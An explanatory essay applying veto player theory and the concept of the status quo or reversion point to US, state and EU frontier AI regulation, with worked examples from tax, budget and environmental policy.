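# Veto players and the meaning of the status quo in AI policy

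## Veto players and why many of them make policy hard to change

In political science, veto player theory explains how hard a policy is to change by looking at the actors who must agree to change it. Applying the theory to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the question of what these actors protect when many of them can block change.

The status quo is harder to identify in AI policy than it is for a tax rate. Developers improve their models partly by scaling, which means training successive models with more computing power and usually more data. In the United States, they don't need a general licence to do this. When a bill to regulate them fails, the law stays the same and the scaling continues. Whether the actors who stopped the bill have protected the law or the scaling depends on how one defines the status quo, and almost every result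 in veto player theory depends on that definition.

### Who counts as a veto player

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) gives the standard definition of a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Institutional veto players are created by a constitution, such as the House, the Senate and the President in the United States. Partisan veto players arise from party politics. Where several parties govern together, as in much of Western Europe, each partner can usually stop a bill before it reaches parliament. The analogy between the two kinds is a little loose. A bill becomes law if and only if all the institutional players agree, but coalition partners may agree on a bill and still see their own members vote it down, or a government may replace a reluctant partner's votes with votes from other parties.

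Tsebelis counts only formal power to block legislation, so some classifications look odd. Britain is treated as having one legislative chamber, because the House of Lords can delay a bill but cannot finally stop it. The French president is powerful but is not counted, because the office has no veto over ordinary laws. In Germany the number of veto players varies from bill to bill, since only some laws need the upper house's consent. Courts, powerful interest groups and well-placed individuals can also act as veto players. Tsebelis leaves them out when comparing many countries over long periods, assuming that such variations cancel out, but adds that a case study has to identify all the relevant veto players.

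Any application to AI policy is a case study in this sense, so the list of players needs a justification. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, warns that researchers who freely split or merge actors as they go can construct a veto player explanation of virtually anything. One of his examples is a study of pension reform in which a powerful British government made concessions that the theory did not predict. The study reconciled the concessions with the theory by dividing the British executive into separate players.

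Much of the literature uses the term "veto points" instead. A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which someone can stop a proposal, such as a committee, a floor vote or a court's review. Ganghof traces the systematic comparison of these stages to Immergut's 1992 study of health politics in the United States, France and Switzerland. Immergut emphasised the opportunities they gave interest groups to block reform. A count of veto points gives the number of opportunities to stop a bill, but whether anyone will use them depends on which veto players control each stage and what policies they want.

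### The winset

Suppose every possible policy on frontier AI can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no obligations on developers) to 100 (a ban on training new frontier models). Suppose also that the status quo is at 10, a light set of rules. These numbers are invented. Each player has a preferred point and accepts a proposal only if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. If the preferred point is *x* and the status quo is *q*, Ganghof gives the acceptable range as *q* to 2*x* − *q*. The two ends of this range are equally far from *x*.

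A player at 30 will then accept anything between 10 and 50. For a player at 70 the formula gives an upper limit of 130, which is off the scale, so this player accepts anything from 10 up. If both must agree, only proposals between 10 and 50 can pass. That range is the winset of the status quo, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to it. (At exactly 50 the player at 30 is indifferent, and the usual convention is that an indifferent player says yes.)

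Tsebelis uses the size of the winset as a stand-in for policy stability, his term for how hard it is to change the status quo. A small winset offers few alternatives, and an outside constraint may well rule those out. The alternatives also lie near the status quo, so any change will be modest, and the players may not bother if negotiating takes much time or effort. Change is impossible if the winset is empty, but it isn't certain even if the winset is large. A government with a single veto player can leave a law alone for decades because it likes the law.

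Real disputes often have more than one dimension. In Tsebelis's example, three legislators choose the sizes of the defence and social security budgets. The proposals each legislator would accept fill a circle centred on the combination that legislator likes best, with the status quo on its edge. The winset is the area where the circles of the necessary players overlap. If any two of the three can pass a budget, there are three such areas, and some pair can always find an alternative it prefers unless the three legislators' favourite combinations lie on one line. If two particular legislators must both agree, only the overlap between their circles remains, and if all three must agree, the winset may be empty.

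### Number, distance and cohesion

The budget example illustrates the theory's first proposition, that adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset. If four players accept a proposal, the first three of them do too. On the strictness scale, a new player at 5 would think even the present light rules too heavy. This player would accept only proposals between 0 and 10, while the other two accept only proposals above 10. The winset would be empty, and the players at 30 and 70 could not get the stricter rules they want.

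Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, finds that policy in the European Union became easier to change when individual governments lost their vetoes. An informal understanding, the Luxembourg compromise, had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, so every government held a veto. From 1987 the Single European Act allowed a qualified majority to decide instead. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The case is suggestive, but the new voting rule may not explain everything that followed, because the governments had themselves accepted it, presumably because most of them wanted the market.

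Adding a veto player does not always shrink the winset. If the third player is at 50 instead of 5, this player accepts anything between 10 and 90. That range includes everything the first two can agree on, so the winset stays at 10 to 50. Tsebelis calls this absorption. In the 1995 article, the rule covered only two bodies with identical political composition, such as two chambers with the same majority, which count as one. By 2000 Tsebelis had extended it to any player who stands among the others, in any number of dimensions, with a short proof by contradiction. Suppose all the original players preferred some proposal to the status quo and the newcomer did not. Then the line midway between the proposal and the status quo, at right angles to the path from one to the other, would have all the original players on the proposal's side and the newcomer on the other. This contradicts the assumption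 that the newcomer stands among them.

In France, for example, President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing parliamentary majority and refused to sign its government's ordinances. Ordinances needed his signature, so the majority had to reintroduce the measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. If the president had come from the majority's own side, the choice between an ordinance and a law would have made no political difference.

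Because of absorption, the number of veto players alone can be a poor guide to how hard policy is to change. With the status quo at 10, ten players spread between 45 and 55 could agree on anything up to 80, but two players at 20 and 80 could agree on nothing above 30. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) therefore advises looking at the players' positions relative to one another as well as their number.

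The second proposition is that moving players further apart along the same line never enlarges the winset and often shrinks it. In the earlier example, with players at 30 and 70, moving the first down to 20 shrinks the winset from 10–50 to 10–30. Moving the second up to 90 instead leaves the winset unchanged, because the player at 30 already sets its upper limit.

The third factor, cohesion, concerns players that are groups. Members of a chamber or a party disagree, and when the group decides by simple majority, their disagreement tends to make the status quo easier to change. Different majorities can form behind different packages, including some that lie further from the group's centre than the status quo does. Tsebelis measures this effect using the yolk, a central region from the mathematics of voting that is smaller when the group is more cohesive. If the yolk has radius *r* and its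 centre lies at distance *d* from the status quo, everything that a majority might prefer to the status quo falls within a distance of *d* + 2*r* from that centre. For a single person, *r* is zero. The extra 2*r* is small, but Tsebelis thinks it helps explain American health policy in the 1990s. The status quo lay between the positions of the House, the Senate and the President, so three individuals in those positions could not have agreed on any change. In his account, small changes remained possible after the ambitious Clinton plan failed because the House and Senate were large assemblies.

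Under a supermajority rule, the effect of cohesion reverses. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100 and members' views are widely scattered, the sixtieth vote is far from the centre and fewer proposals can get enough support. This matters for any American example because the US Senate uses such a rule for most important bills.

### Pivots and the gridlock interval

Forty-one senators can keep a bill from a vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. A president can veto a bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* builds a theory of American lawmaking on these two thresholds. The deciding vote on a bill is the one that ends the filibuster or overrides the veto, so a simple majority is often not enough.

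Brady and Volden, in *Revolving Gridlock*, line up the senators from left to right. With a conservative president, the forty-first senator from the left is the filibuster pivot, whose vote decides whether a filibuster against a move to the right will hold. The sixty-seventh is the veto pivot, whose vote decides whether the president's veto of a move to the left will stand. (A president who is more centrist than the veto pivot takes over that role.) These two senators are in effect veto players, because a law that lies between them can't move right without the filibuster pivot's consent or left without the veto pivot's. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, state the general rule that the existing statute stays in force unless both pivots consent to a new one.

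The gridlock interval is the range between the preferred points of the outermost veto players. A policy inside that range cannot be changed with every veto player's consent. Magazinnik, teaching Krehbiel's model in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, notes that the interval's width determines how much a legislature can do. The interval comes from the voting rules and the spread of opinion, so it does not vanish when one party wins full control of government. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) derives gridlock under both unified and divided government.

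When the status quo lies outside the interval, change is possible, and the possible outcomes can be calculated as on the strictness scale. In 1989 the US minimum wage was $3.35 an hour. Brady and Volden place the veto pivot's preferred wage at $4.00. That legislator would prefer any wage between $3.35 and $4.65 to the existing one, because both ends of that range are 65 cents from $4.00. Brady and Volden therefore expected a new wage between $4.00 and $4.65, and the Democrats' opening proposal was $4.65.

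On the strictness scale, the gridlock interval for the players at 30 and 70 runs from 30 to 70. The status quo of 10 lay outside it, so they could agree on a change. If the status quo is 40 instead, the player at 30 thinks the rules are too strict and accepts only proposals between 20 and 40. The player at 70 still thinks they are too lax and accepts only proposals from 40 up, so the two are deadlocked.

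### Who makes the proposal

A winset shows what could pass. To say what will pass, one has to know who makes the offer. An agenda setter is the actor who chooses which proposal the veto players must accept or reject, and a rational agenda setter picks whatever point in the winset suits it best. For the players at 30 and 70, the outcomes at four different positions of the status quo are these:

| Status quo | Winset | Outcome if the player at 30 proposes | Outcome if the player at 70 proposes |
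|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 to 35 | 30 | 35 |
| 40 | empty | no change | no change |
| 90 | 50 to 90 | 50 | 70 |

With a status quo of 10, the order of moves alone can change the outcome by twenty points of strictness, compared with only five at a status quo of 25. Tsebelis concludes more generally that agenda control matters less as policy stability rises, and not at all when no change is possible. An absorbed player can also matter if it controls the agenda. The player at 50 had no effect on the winset, but it could get the others to accept 50 if it made the proposal.

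In the United States, on Tsebelis's account, the power to set the agenda belongs mainly to Congress, which presents the president with a finished bill to sign or veto. Congressional committees considered so many contradictory changes to the Clinton health plan that there was soon no draft left to defend. In parliamentary systems, the government usually writes the bill and holds the advantage. The advantage also depends on having a monopoly on proposals. Chen and Ordeshook (1998) model a committee that decides by unanimity and whose members can make proposals in turn or at random, and find that controlling the agenda need not be an overwhelming advantage.

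All this assumes that a player accepts any improvement, however slight. Ganghof doubts it, because an opposition party that helps a government pass a law may lose votes, and may hold out for a larger policy gain to compensate. He measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its preferred point that a player will tolerate in a new policy, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is one. If the player at 70 has a ratio of 0.6 and the status quo is back at 10, the player is 60 from the status quo, so it will tolerate a distance of 36 and reject anything below 34. The winset shrinks to 34–50, and the player at 30 can no longer get its favourite policy through. A supporter of strict rules who votes against a weak bill may be holding out in this way, and the bill then fails even though both sides prefer its contents to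 the existing law.

### Difficulty and direction

A large number of veto players, or a wide distance between them, makes the existing policy hard to change, whether it is lax or strict. In the last row of the table, the same two players face a status quo of 90 and agree to loosen the rules. A third player at 95 would block that change.

Tsebelis applies his theory to government budgets. He expects many veto players to make deficits hard to change, so that high deficits persist in a country used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits persist in Switzerland. Many economists had argued instead that numerous veto players cause deficits, since each demands a share of the spending. Tsebelis compares institutions to shells, because their effects depend on the actors who occupy them. He thinks whether stability is good also depends on the actors, since people will want institutions that preserve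 the status quo if they like it and institutions that can act quickly if they don't. He calls this a tautology and says he is surprised that people so often miss it.

Two of the model's assumptions are somewhat doubtful for AI policy. The first is that players give every issue the same weight and make no side payments. Ganghof points out that without this assumption very little follows from the number of veto players, because players who care about different issues can trade. The player at 5, who blocked all stricter rules, might accept a policy at 30 in exchange for something it values more, such as a single federal standard in place of many state ones.

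The other assumption is that preferences do not change. Players want policies largely for their results, so an event that changes their beliefs about which policies produce those results can move their preferred points. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, Labor governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, though they did not favor lower taxes for the rich in principle. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about the effects of high rates. A serious accident with an AI system could similarly shift the player at 5 to 30 and create a winset where there was none, even though every player would still have a veto.

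Even with preferences and institutions fixed, though, the position of the status quo can decide the result. Moving it from 10 to 40 turned a negotiation with forty points of room into a deadlock. Placing frontier AI at 10 assumes that if a bill fails, what remains is the law in force. Tsebelis remarked in passing that "default solution" would be a more appropriate term than "status quo". Companies keep scaling AI while legislators disagree, so the default may include much more than the law.

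## What "status quo" can mean

People use "status quo" to mean at least four different things. It can mean the statute in force or the way officials administer it. It can also mean the outcome in the world, such as how many people have health insurance or how polluted a river is. Finally, it can mean the reversion point, which is what happens if the players reach no agreement.

The four meanings are often so similar that nobody needs to distinguish them. If the law sets a minimum wage of $3.35 an hour and employers obey it, then the statute, the policy and the lowest wage people earn are all $3.35. The wage stays at $3.35 if a bill to raise it fails, though inflation slowly reduces what it buys. The distinctions matter when an agency has discretion, when conditions change, or when a law contains an expiry date.

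Callander and Krehbiel separate three of the four in a formal model. In it, a statute is a set of permitted policies, and an agency picks one of them. The outcome is *x* = *p* + *ω*, where *p* is the chosen policy and *ω* is the state of the world at the time.

Suppose a statute lets an agency set the obligations on AI developers anywhere from 5 to 20 on the strictness scale, and the agency chooses 10. The statute already allows a new agency head to move the policy to 15 without any legislator's approval. Now suppose the agency stays at 10 but the world changes, so that *ω* falls from 0 to −4. The outcome drops to 6, although neither the legislature nor the agency has changed anything.

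In this model, the legislature and the agency each act twice, and each stage begins with something inherited from the previous one. Because "status quo" would mean different things at different stages, Callander and Krehbiel instead refer to pre-existing statutes and pre-existing policies. They likewise distinguish three kinds of gridlock: statutory gridlock, when the legislature keeps the statute it inherited; policy gridlock, when the agency repeats its earlier choice; and outcome gridlock, when the result stays the same. These need not occur together. If *ω* fell to −4, for example, the agency would have to raise the policy to 14 to keep the outcome at 10. With the statute unchanged, there would be statutory and outcome gridlock but not policy gridlock.

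### Tsebelis's usage

Tsebelis uses more than one of these meanings. *Veto Players* refers to changing "the (legislative) status quo", and *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS* (Tsebelis 2005), a paper on voting rules in the European Union, defines veto players by their power over the "legislative status quo". Both phrases refer to the statute. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, however, describes every new policy outcome as a departure from "a previous policy outcome", which it calls the status quo.

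This is partly a matter of wording, since political scientists often use "policy outcome" to mean whatever law a vote produces. But some of Tsebelis's examples need the wider reading. When he discusses whether policy stability is desirable, his undesirable status quos include the French ancien régime and South Africa under minority rule, which were whole political orders. He also mentions the oil shock of the 1970s, a price change that no legislature enacted. It disrupted growth in many countries, though he notes that a rise in the oil price is welcome in a country that produces oil. His prediction that high deficits will persist in Italy also concerns an outcome, because a deficit depends on growth and interest rates as well as on budget laws.

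Tsebelis thinks "default" would be more accurate than "status quo", but he keeps "status quo" because the two usually coincide. In some countries, parliamentary rules require a final vote between the status quo and the bill as it emerged from debate. He cites Herbert Döring's study of eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, in which parliaments held such a vote on 73 percent of 541 bills. For the other bills, the default came from the rules or from a separate vote in parliament. He adds that a majority that expects a bad result can take steps to abort the procedure. This defence of the term is reasonable where legislators control the default, but less convincing where the default takes effect on a date set by an earlier legislature or depends on people outside the legislature.

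Even with a settled definition, the status quo is hard to locate. Tsebelis thinks one can predict results quite well from the players' preferences, the identity of the agenda setter and the position of the status quo. Often some of that information is missing, and he then predicts only policy stability, which requires less. Many models of legislatures can't be tested without a measure of where the status quo lies, and Richman (2011) reports in *Parties, Pivots, and Policy* that such measures have proved extremely difficult to construct. Richman's own method estimates where policies lie relative to legislators' preferences. Ganghof points out that Tsebelis's study of European labour laws places all the parties on one left–right scale but has to assume that the status quo is not on that scale. Ganghof doubts that a test of this kind could either confirm or refute the theory.

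The choice between policies and outcomes can also change who counts as a veto player. In Ganghof's example of German tax law, the parties and the judges of the Constitutional Court both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. If one places them by the outcomes they want, the judges stand among the parties, and the absorption rule no longer counts them as veto players. But the parties also have to think about budgets, elections and efficiency, so they almost always favour unequal taxes, whereas the court has to consider which taxes are legally defensible. If one places them by the policies they would accept, the judges stand well away from the parties, and they became crucial veto players in German tax policy.

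### How a bad reversion point helps the proposer

In bargaining, the reversion point matters most, because it determines what each player gets by refusing. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out the consequences for local referendums on public spending. In its model, only an official, such as a school superintendent, can propose a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. The paper defines the "status quo" as the situation that prevails if the voters reject the proposal. The law usually fixes this, and it may be last year's budget or no budget at all.

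Suppose the voter in the middle wants to spend $10 million on schools, and dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. Like the players on the strictness scale, this voter accepts any budget that is at least as close to the preferred one as the budget that applies after a rejection. The official's best proposal therefore depends on the reversion point:

| Budget if voters reject the proposal | Largest budget that passes | Excess over what the middle voter wants |
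|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| $8 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| $10 million | no increase passes | none |

The middle voter prefers a budget of $10 million in every row. If a rejection would close the schools, the voter accepts $20 million, twice that amount. If a rejection would leave $8 million, the official can get only $12 million. In each of the first three rows, the approved budget is exactly as bad for the voter as the reversion point, so the official takes the whole gain from reaching agreement. When the reversion point is above $10 million, the official has nothing to propose, because the voter would reject any further increase.

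Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval, a result they called seemingly perverse. An official who can levy $8 million without a vote can no longer threaten to close the schools, so the final budget falls from $20 million to $12 million. The exact figures depend on the middle voter's tastes being symmetrical, but a lower reversion point lets the official win a larger budget as long as each voter has one preferred budget and likes other budgets less the further they lie from it in either direction.

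The reversion point can be a physical object as well as a sum of money or a rule. In another of their examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge that would require destroying the old one. If voters reject the proposal, they keep the old bridge. Standard cost-benefit analysis implies that the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, provided that replacement is worthwhile. But because the department controls the proposal, voters will approve more spending if the old bridge is worse.

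Oregon's school districts provided a test of the theory. Each district could levy a certain amount without a vote, calculated from a base tied to its spending in 1916, plus 6 percent a year. In many districts this amount was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low base would spend more than districts with a substantial one. In 1987 Oregon introduced a "safety net", which allowed a district whose voters rejected a levy to spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the reversion point as a threat to win relatively large budgets. Romer and Rosenthal were testing their own theory, but the evidence is fairly strong because the reversion rule changed while the school districts stayed the same.

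Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, report a result by Primo that if both sides know each other's preferences, the proposer makes the same offer whether there is one round of bargaining or many. This casts doubt on the idea that a voter who expects a second proposal might hold out for a better one. The proof assumes that the reversion point is the same in every round that ends without agreement, so it does not cover a dispute in which the reversion point gets worse for one side over time.

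Romer and Rosenthal also discussed a 1976 bill in Congress that would have required federal programmes to obtain new budget authority at least every five years. Its supporters hoped to eliminate outdated programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal suggested that it could instead raise spending on programmes that most legislators wanted to keep. If an agency controlled its own budget proposal and the committees were too busy to review it properly, the agency could make them choose between a large budget and none.

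### Tax cuts with an expiry date

A sunset clause makes a law, or part of one, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Republicans in Congress attached such clauses to the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which they passed through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. In *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift*, Farrell (2010) described a disagreement about whom the clauses would help.

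Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson had argued in their book *Off-Center* that the expiry clauses favoured the tax-cutters. By the expiry date, taxpayers would be used to the lower rates, and politicians who let the cuts lapse would be taking away an existing benefit. Wealthy taxpayers, who gained most, would also be well placed to complain. Farrell thought the Republicans might have miscalculated. If Congress did nothing, the old rates would return, so opponents of the cuts only had to block a renewal. The cuts' defenders had enough senators to obstruct a tax increase but probably not enough to pass a new law. Farrell suggested that smaller cuts with no expiry date might have served them better, because opponents would then have needed the votes for a repeal.

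This case involves all four meanings of "status quo". In mid-2010, the statute set the lower rates and the date they would end. The policy was to collect tax at the lower rates, and the outcome included higher after-tax incomes and lost revenue. The reversion point was a return to the old rates in January 2011. Hacker and Pierson's argument rests on the policy that people were used to, and Farrell's rests on the reversion point.

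Farrell wrote before anyone knew what would happen to the cuts. Congress extended the lower income tax rates for two years in December 2010. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent but restored the old top rate for couples with taxable incomes above $450,000. Hacker and Pierson were right that most of the cuts would survive. But the expiry date probably also helped opponents of the cuts, because it would have been harder to restore the higher top rate through an ordinary repeal.

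### Current law and current policy

A similar dispute arose in 2025. Most of the individual income tax cuts that Congress had passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and the Republican majority in the Senate wanted to make them permanent. Budget officials estimate a bill's cost by comparing it with a baseline, a projection of revenue and spending without the bill. Extending temporary tax cuts has a cost under a current-law baseline, which assumes that they end on schedule, but not under a current-policy baseline, which assumes that they continue.

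The Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that prepares these estimates, calculated the effect of the Senate's bill both ways. The bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to current law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion relative to the current-policy baseline. The difference of roughly $3.8 trillion came entirely from the choice of baseline.

The choice of baseline, and so of the status quo, also helped to decide whether the Senate minority had a veto over making the tax cuts permanent. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but a Senate rule forbids it to increase deficits beyond the years that the budget plan covers, unless sixty senators vote to waive the rule. On a current-law baseline, permanent tax cuts would have broken this rule. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chair of the Budget Committee, adopted the current-policy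 baseline. The Democrats objected, the majority upheld Graham's choice, and the bill became law in July.

The current-policy baseline described the taxes people were paying, and the current-law baseline described what the statute provided for. The reversion point was current law, because if the bill had failed and Congress had done nothing else, tax rates would have risen in January 2026, whichever baseline the Senate used. Congress might have done something else, since neither party wanted taxes to rise for most households, but that is a forecast about another decision with its own veto players.

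### Two readings of "no action"

When a US federal agency prepares an environmental impact statement, it compares its proposal with taking no action. In guidance issued in 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, gave "no action" two interpretations. If an agency is revising a plan for an activity already under way, such as managing public land, "no action" means continuing the present course. If someone proposes a new project, it means that the project does not take place.

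Under this guidance, "no action" on a new forest plan could mean that logging continues at its present rate, while "no action" on a proposed dam would mean that nobody builds it. An agency that fails to reach a decision produces these same outcomes, because the logging already has permission and the dam does not.

The council also told agencies to include in "no action" what other people would predictably do as a result. For example, if refusing permission for a railway to an industrial facility would lead to a new road and more trucks, the agency had to count the effects of the road and the trucks, not just describe the present landscape.

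### The day after a decision fails

A simple way to find the reversion point in cases like these is to name the decision and the people who must agree to it, then ask what happens the day after it fails. Before 1987, if Oregon voters rejected a school levy, the district had only the amount it could raise without their approval. If an agency fails to agree on a new forest plan, logging continues under the old one. If the railway is refused, work may begin on the road.

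A description of the status quo should include changes that the law has already scheduled. If the tax bill had failed in July 2025, people would have paid the same rates the next day, but their taxes would have gone up in January. The description should also distinguish what follows automatically from what requires a further decision, because that decision may fail as well.

In AI policy, the status quo that a veto preserves depends on which decision is being made. Suppose Congress is voting on a bill that would require developers to obtain a licence before they train a frontier model. If a senator blocks the bill, developers can keep training without a licence. Now suppose the bill has passed and a regulator is considering a developer's application. If the regulator withholds the licence, the developer cannot begin the training run.

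## The status quo as the law in force

If the status quo is the law in force, veto players favour AI developers. When they block a bill, the existing law stays in place, and in the United States that law lets companies train and release frontier models without anyone's approval. People who block new laws therefore protect that permission, whether or not they mean to, and the more veto players there are, the harder it is to remove.

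Veto player theory normally assumes that veto players vote on laws. Tsebelis starts from legislation because he regards policies as the main thing a political system produces. Legislation is also practical to work with, because anyone can look up a statute and work out whose consent an amendment would need, whereas senators do not vote on the size of a company's next training run.

When a bill fails, existing law stays in force, almost by definition. Besides the duties it imposes today, a statute may contain start dates, expiry dates and powers that officials have yet to use. These also stay in force when a bill fails, so the legal baseline has to include them.

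No federal statute gives companies a right to train frontier models. They may do it because nobody has forbidden it. This permission is weaker than one written into a federal statute, because a state legislature, an agency with broad powers or a court deciding a lawsuit can narrow it without any action by Congress. Blocking bills in Congress therefore protects developers only from stricter rules that have to come from Congress.

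### What the law required in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, but three states have.

| State law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Optional | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Optional | No |
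| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yearly from 2028 | Yes |

All three laws require a large developer to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and take measures to reduce that risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same core requirements in European and voluntary rules. None of the three laws requires a developer to obtain approval before training or releasing a model.

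Their reach is also narrow. The main duties in California and New York fall on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and only for models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS uses, knew of three such models in May 2026. It put about fifteen more between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties from 10<sup>25</sup>, so it would cover all eighteen. (Developers seldom publish these figures, so the counts are rough.)

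CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Veto player theory would predict this, because the alternatives that all veto players prefer to a light status quo usually lie close to it. But the sample is small, and lobbying could have produced the same pattern. Legislators dropped mandatory audits from the California and New York bills, but the audits survived in Illinois, which suggests that the particular players matter as well.

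General liability law applies too. Someone injured by a product can sue its maker, and a court can award damages even if no statute mentions AI. Courts have not settled how far this extends to AI models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user. Liability applies after harm occurs and does not stop a company from training a model, but the prospect of paying damages may affect what the company releases. Judges can also extend liability case by case, without a vote in the legislature.

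"Little regulation" thus fairly describes federal statutes and the rules on who may train a model, but it leaves out the duties to publish, assess and report that are now part of the baseline, and the audits that one state will later require.

### Vetoes also keep rules in place

Once a rule exists, the players who could have blocked it need other players' consent to remove it. Suppose two players, at 5 and 30 on the strictness scale, must both agree to any federal law. If the status quo is 10, it stays there, because one player wants looser rules and the other wants stricter ones. Now suppose state laws raise the rules that companies face to 20. The two players are still deadlocked, so the rules stay at 20. The player at 5 could have blocked a federal law that raised the rules above 10, but now needs the other player's consent to a federal law that returns them to 10.

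Members of Congress who support light regulation have been in roughly this position since 2025. They need a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise had just collapsed, and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted with the majority to remove it. The vote protected the states' power to pass new AI laws, as well as existing state laws on matters such as deepfakes. It did not protect any state's frontier AI law, because neither California nor New York had enacted one yet. California did so in September and New York in December.

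Preemption failed again in December 2025, when its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and congressional leaders left it out. As of December 2026, Congress has still not passed it. The second failure fits the theory better than the first because SB 53 was already law by then, so a rule for frontier developers stayed in place. It is also easier to explain, because a filibuster can block an ordinary preemption bill but could not have blocked the moratorium, which was part of a reconciliation bill.

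In December 2025 the White House tried to bypass Congress with an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to list the state laws that conflicted with the administration's lighter approach and refer them to the task force. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Judges would have to strike it down, or state legislators would have to choose the federal money over the law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which suggests that the order had not been enough.

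State laws may also change what Congress could agree on. When there were no state rules, a developer who disliked regulation had no reason to want a federal statute. A developer who faces different reporting deadlines in three states might accept somewhat stricter federal rules in order to have only one set to follow. CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for such a statute. If so, the states will have strengthened the bargaining position of those in Congress who want regulation, much as a higher reversion budget strengthened that of Oregon's voters.

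### Laws that have not started yet

As of 5 December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, but it will take effect on 1 January 2027 if nobody in the state acts. A list of the duties in force on 5 December would therefore omit the act and be out of date within a month.

While RAISE was a bill, its opponents could win by persuading either the legislature not to pass it or the governor not to sign it. Now that it is law, they need both the legislature and the governor to agree to a delay, unless Congress or a court intervenes. Inaction therefore now helps the people who want the law's duties to apply.

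In Tsebelis's account of the negotiations over a European constitution, delay had the opposite effect. The Treaty of Nice had set demanding voting rules for the EU's Council of Ministers. With twenty-five member states, only 3.6 percent of the possible coalitions could pass a decision. A proposal in 2003 would have raised the figure to about 22 percent. As Tsebelis admits, these percentages do not take governments' preferences into account, so they measure how demanding the rule is, not how often the Council would agree. Spain and Poland, which had unusually favourable voting weights under Nice, vetoed the proposal. A German newspaper reported that the Italian prime minister might offer to start the new system in 2014 instead of 2009. Tsebelis remarks that such a delay keeps the Nice Treaty in place.

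Spain and Poland did not need to win a vote for those extra years, because the new system could not begin without their consent. If the governments had already ratified a treaty with a 2009 start date, Spain and Poland would have had to persuade all the others to postpone it.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, raised the same issue. It set 2 August 2026 as the start date for many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, in some cases until December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Postponing them required changing the law, so the European Parliament and the Council both had to agree. Until they did, the August date stood, so a member of the Parliament who wanted the duties to start on time only had to hold up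 the negotiations. A member willing to accept a delay could use the deadline to ask for something in return.

A law's scheduled start date can change. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature and the governor agreed to delay it until the end of June. Any description of Colorado's baseline before August 2025 should still include the February date, because the law would have taken effect then without that agreement.

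### Powers that officials have not used

Agencies also hold powers under old statutes, sometimes for decades, without applying them to a new technology. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the government on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left the 1950 law in force.

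Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), appeared to leave the permission to release models intact. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence or permit, but section 5(a) preserves whatever authority the law already gives agencies.

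Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued that the administration could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory in Trump's new order without invoking an existing statute or persuading Congress to pass a new one. The order invoked no statute, but ten days after Trump signed it, the administration restricted two models, almost certainly under an existing statute.

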